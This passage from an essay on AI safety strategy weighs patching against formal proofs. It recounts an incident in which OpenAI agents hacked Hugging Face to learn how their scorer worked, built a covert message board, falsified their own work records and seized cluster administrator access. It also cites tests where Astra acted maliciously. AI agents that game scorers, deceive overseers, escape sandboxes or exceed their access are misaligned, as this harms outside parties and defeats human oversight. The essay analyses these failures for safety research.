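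Three outside researchers, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, then spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' behaviour. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they estimated that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, and that around 700 had joined the attack. There was too much material for them to read themselves, so they relied heavily on AI agents that were often unreliable.

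Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended. Within hours they found a way to work out the answers, but they thought an automated scorer would read the records of their work and reject answers they got by cheating. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't make this check, so the attack gained them nothing.

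The agents also tried to falsify their own records, pretending to run one command while running another in about 7% of the records that Wijk and colleagues evaluated. The examples the researchers saw were small experiments. Some other agents read the messages, recognised that the attack was wrong and refused to take part.

OpenAI's security monitoring raised the alarm on 19 July, 11 days after the agents rebuilt their message board and three days after Hugging Face publicly disclosed the intrusion. That day, agents also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters.

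Supporters of patching can point out that the damage was limited and that OpenAI stopped it. The agents obtained some private data and credentials from Hugging Face but didn't affect OpenAI's customers. OpenAI paused training, strengthened its sandboxes and began training models to stop safely when a task is impossible. It now requires monitoring of its more capable models' reasoning whenever they use tools in this kind of training or testing. For the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

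OpenAI also found that it already had safeguards that might have prevented the attack but hadn't used them in these tests. With ChatGPT's normal instructions and surrounding software, the model's tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. OpenAI says its current monitor would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That somewhat overstates how good the monitor is, because OpenAI had improved it using lessons from this incident.

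The incident supports the pessimists in other ways. OpenAI's first repair closed one route but didn't change what led the agents to look for one, and it lasted about two days. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers don't expect better security controls alone to prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

Even the reasons for the agents' behavior were hard to identify. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, had expected to find that the agents were stealing answers, but they already had the answers and were trying to fool the scorer. A developer who acted on her guess might have hidden the answers more carefully, which would have done little to fix the problem.

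In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra treats the falsified records as an especially serious warning. The agents wanted to deceive an automated scorer, but people investigating an incident would read the same records. Cotra thinks the agents could have hidden much more if they had been trying to deceive people, and doubts there will be another warning this clear before it is too late.

I think the incident is good evidence that dangerous faults can appear while people can still stop them. It is much weaker evidence that developers will act on the early signs, because OpenAI had some of those signs in May.

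Later tests suggest that much remains to be repaired. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a critic's post on the forum LessWrong, describes tests of Astra, which OpenAI was preparing when it published its report on the attack. Britain's AI Security Institute found that Astra took malicious actions in simulations up to 12% of the time when it was unclear whether internet access was allowed. The critic compares OpenAI's safety training to "whack-a-mole", saying that its repairs suppress particular failures without removing their cause. A rate from one set of simulations can't show whether the critic is right, but it is far too high to assume that the July repairs solved the general problem.

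### Proofs may also get only one chance

People often use the irreversibility argument to support proofs. Williams-King and colleagues say that developers need formal methods wherever a failure could be catastrophic, and they give NASA as an example of how much care such systems require. Ordinary professional software has about 15 to 50 bugs per 1,000 lines. NASA got this down to about 0.01, or about four bugs in a program of 400,000 lines, at a cost of some $30 million a year. NASA has still lost missions worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

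A proof can fail as irreversibly as a patch if one of its assumptions is wrong. In the example of the car and the van, engineers could correct the assumed braking rate after the car failed to stop in the rain. Böhme's method of repairing proofs also needs someone to survive a successful attack and learn from it. Researchers took nine years to break the Bluetooth pairing protocol that had a security proof, and 14 years to find the error in OCB2's proof. If the first failure of a powerful AI system is final, nobody will be able to make such corrections.

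Suppose a proof depends on ten assumptions about the world, each with an independent 99% chance of being true. The chance that all ten are true is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%. A false assumption doesn't always cause a disaster, but a 10% chance that the guarantee doesn't apply is uncomfortable if there is only one attempt.

Proofs have an advantage if they can rely on the same assumptions for a long time, because the risk that those assumptions are wrong doesn't grow with every cycle. But if each new model needs one new assumption with a 1% chance of being false, the chance that at least one is false reaches 39% after fifty models, the same figure as for patching that makes no progress.

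Developers can also test some assumptions without running the dangerous system. For example, they can measure how well a car brakes on a wet road before letting an AI drive it. But they would have to build an AI more persuasive than any person to directly measure how well it would manipulate its operators.

The Hugging Face incident shows how easily an assumption about a sandbox can be wrong. A proof that the agents couldn't communicate would have had to cover every trace one agent could leave in the shared service for another to find. If the engineers had modelled only the official message channels, the agents could still have built their message board even though the proof was correct.

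OpenAI found that gap because the agents used it and people survived. If nobody could recover from a more capable system's first failure, engineers would have to find every such gap before they switched the system on. The halt that MIRI wants would give them more time to search, but somebody would still have to decide when the search had been thorough enough.
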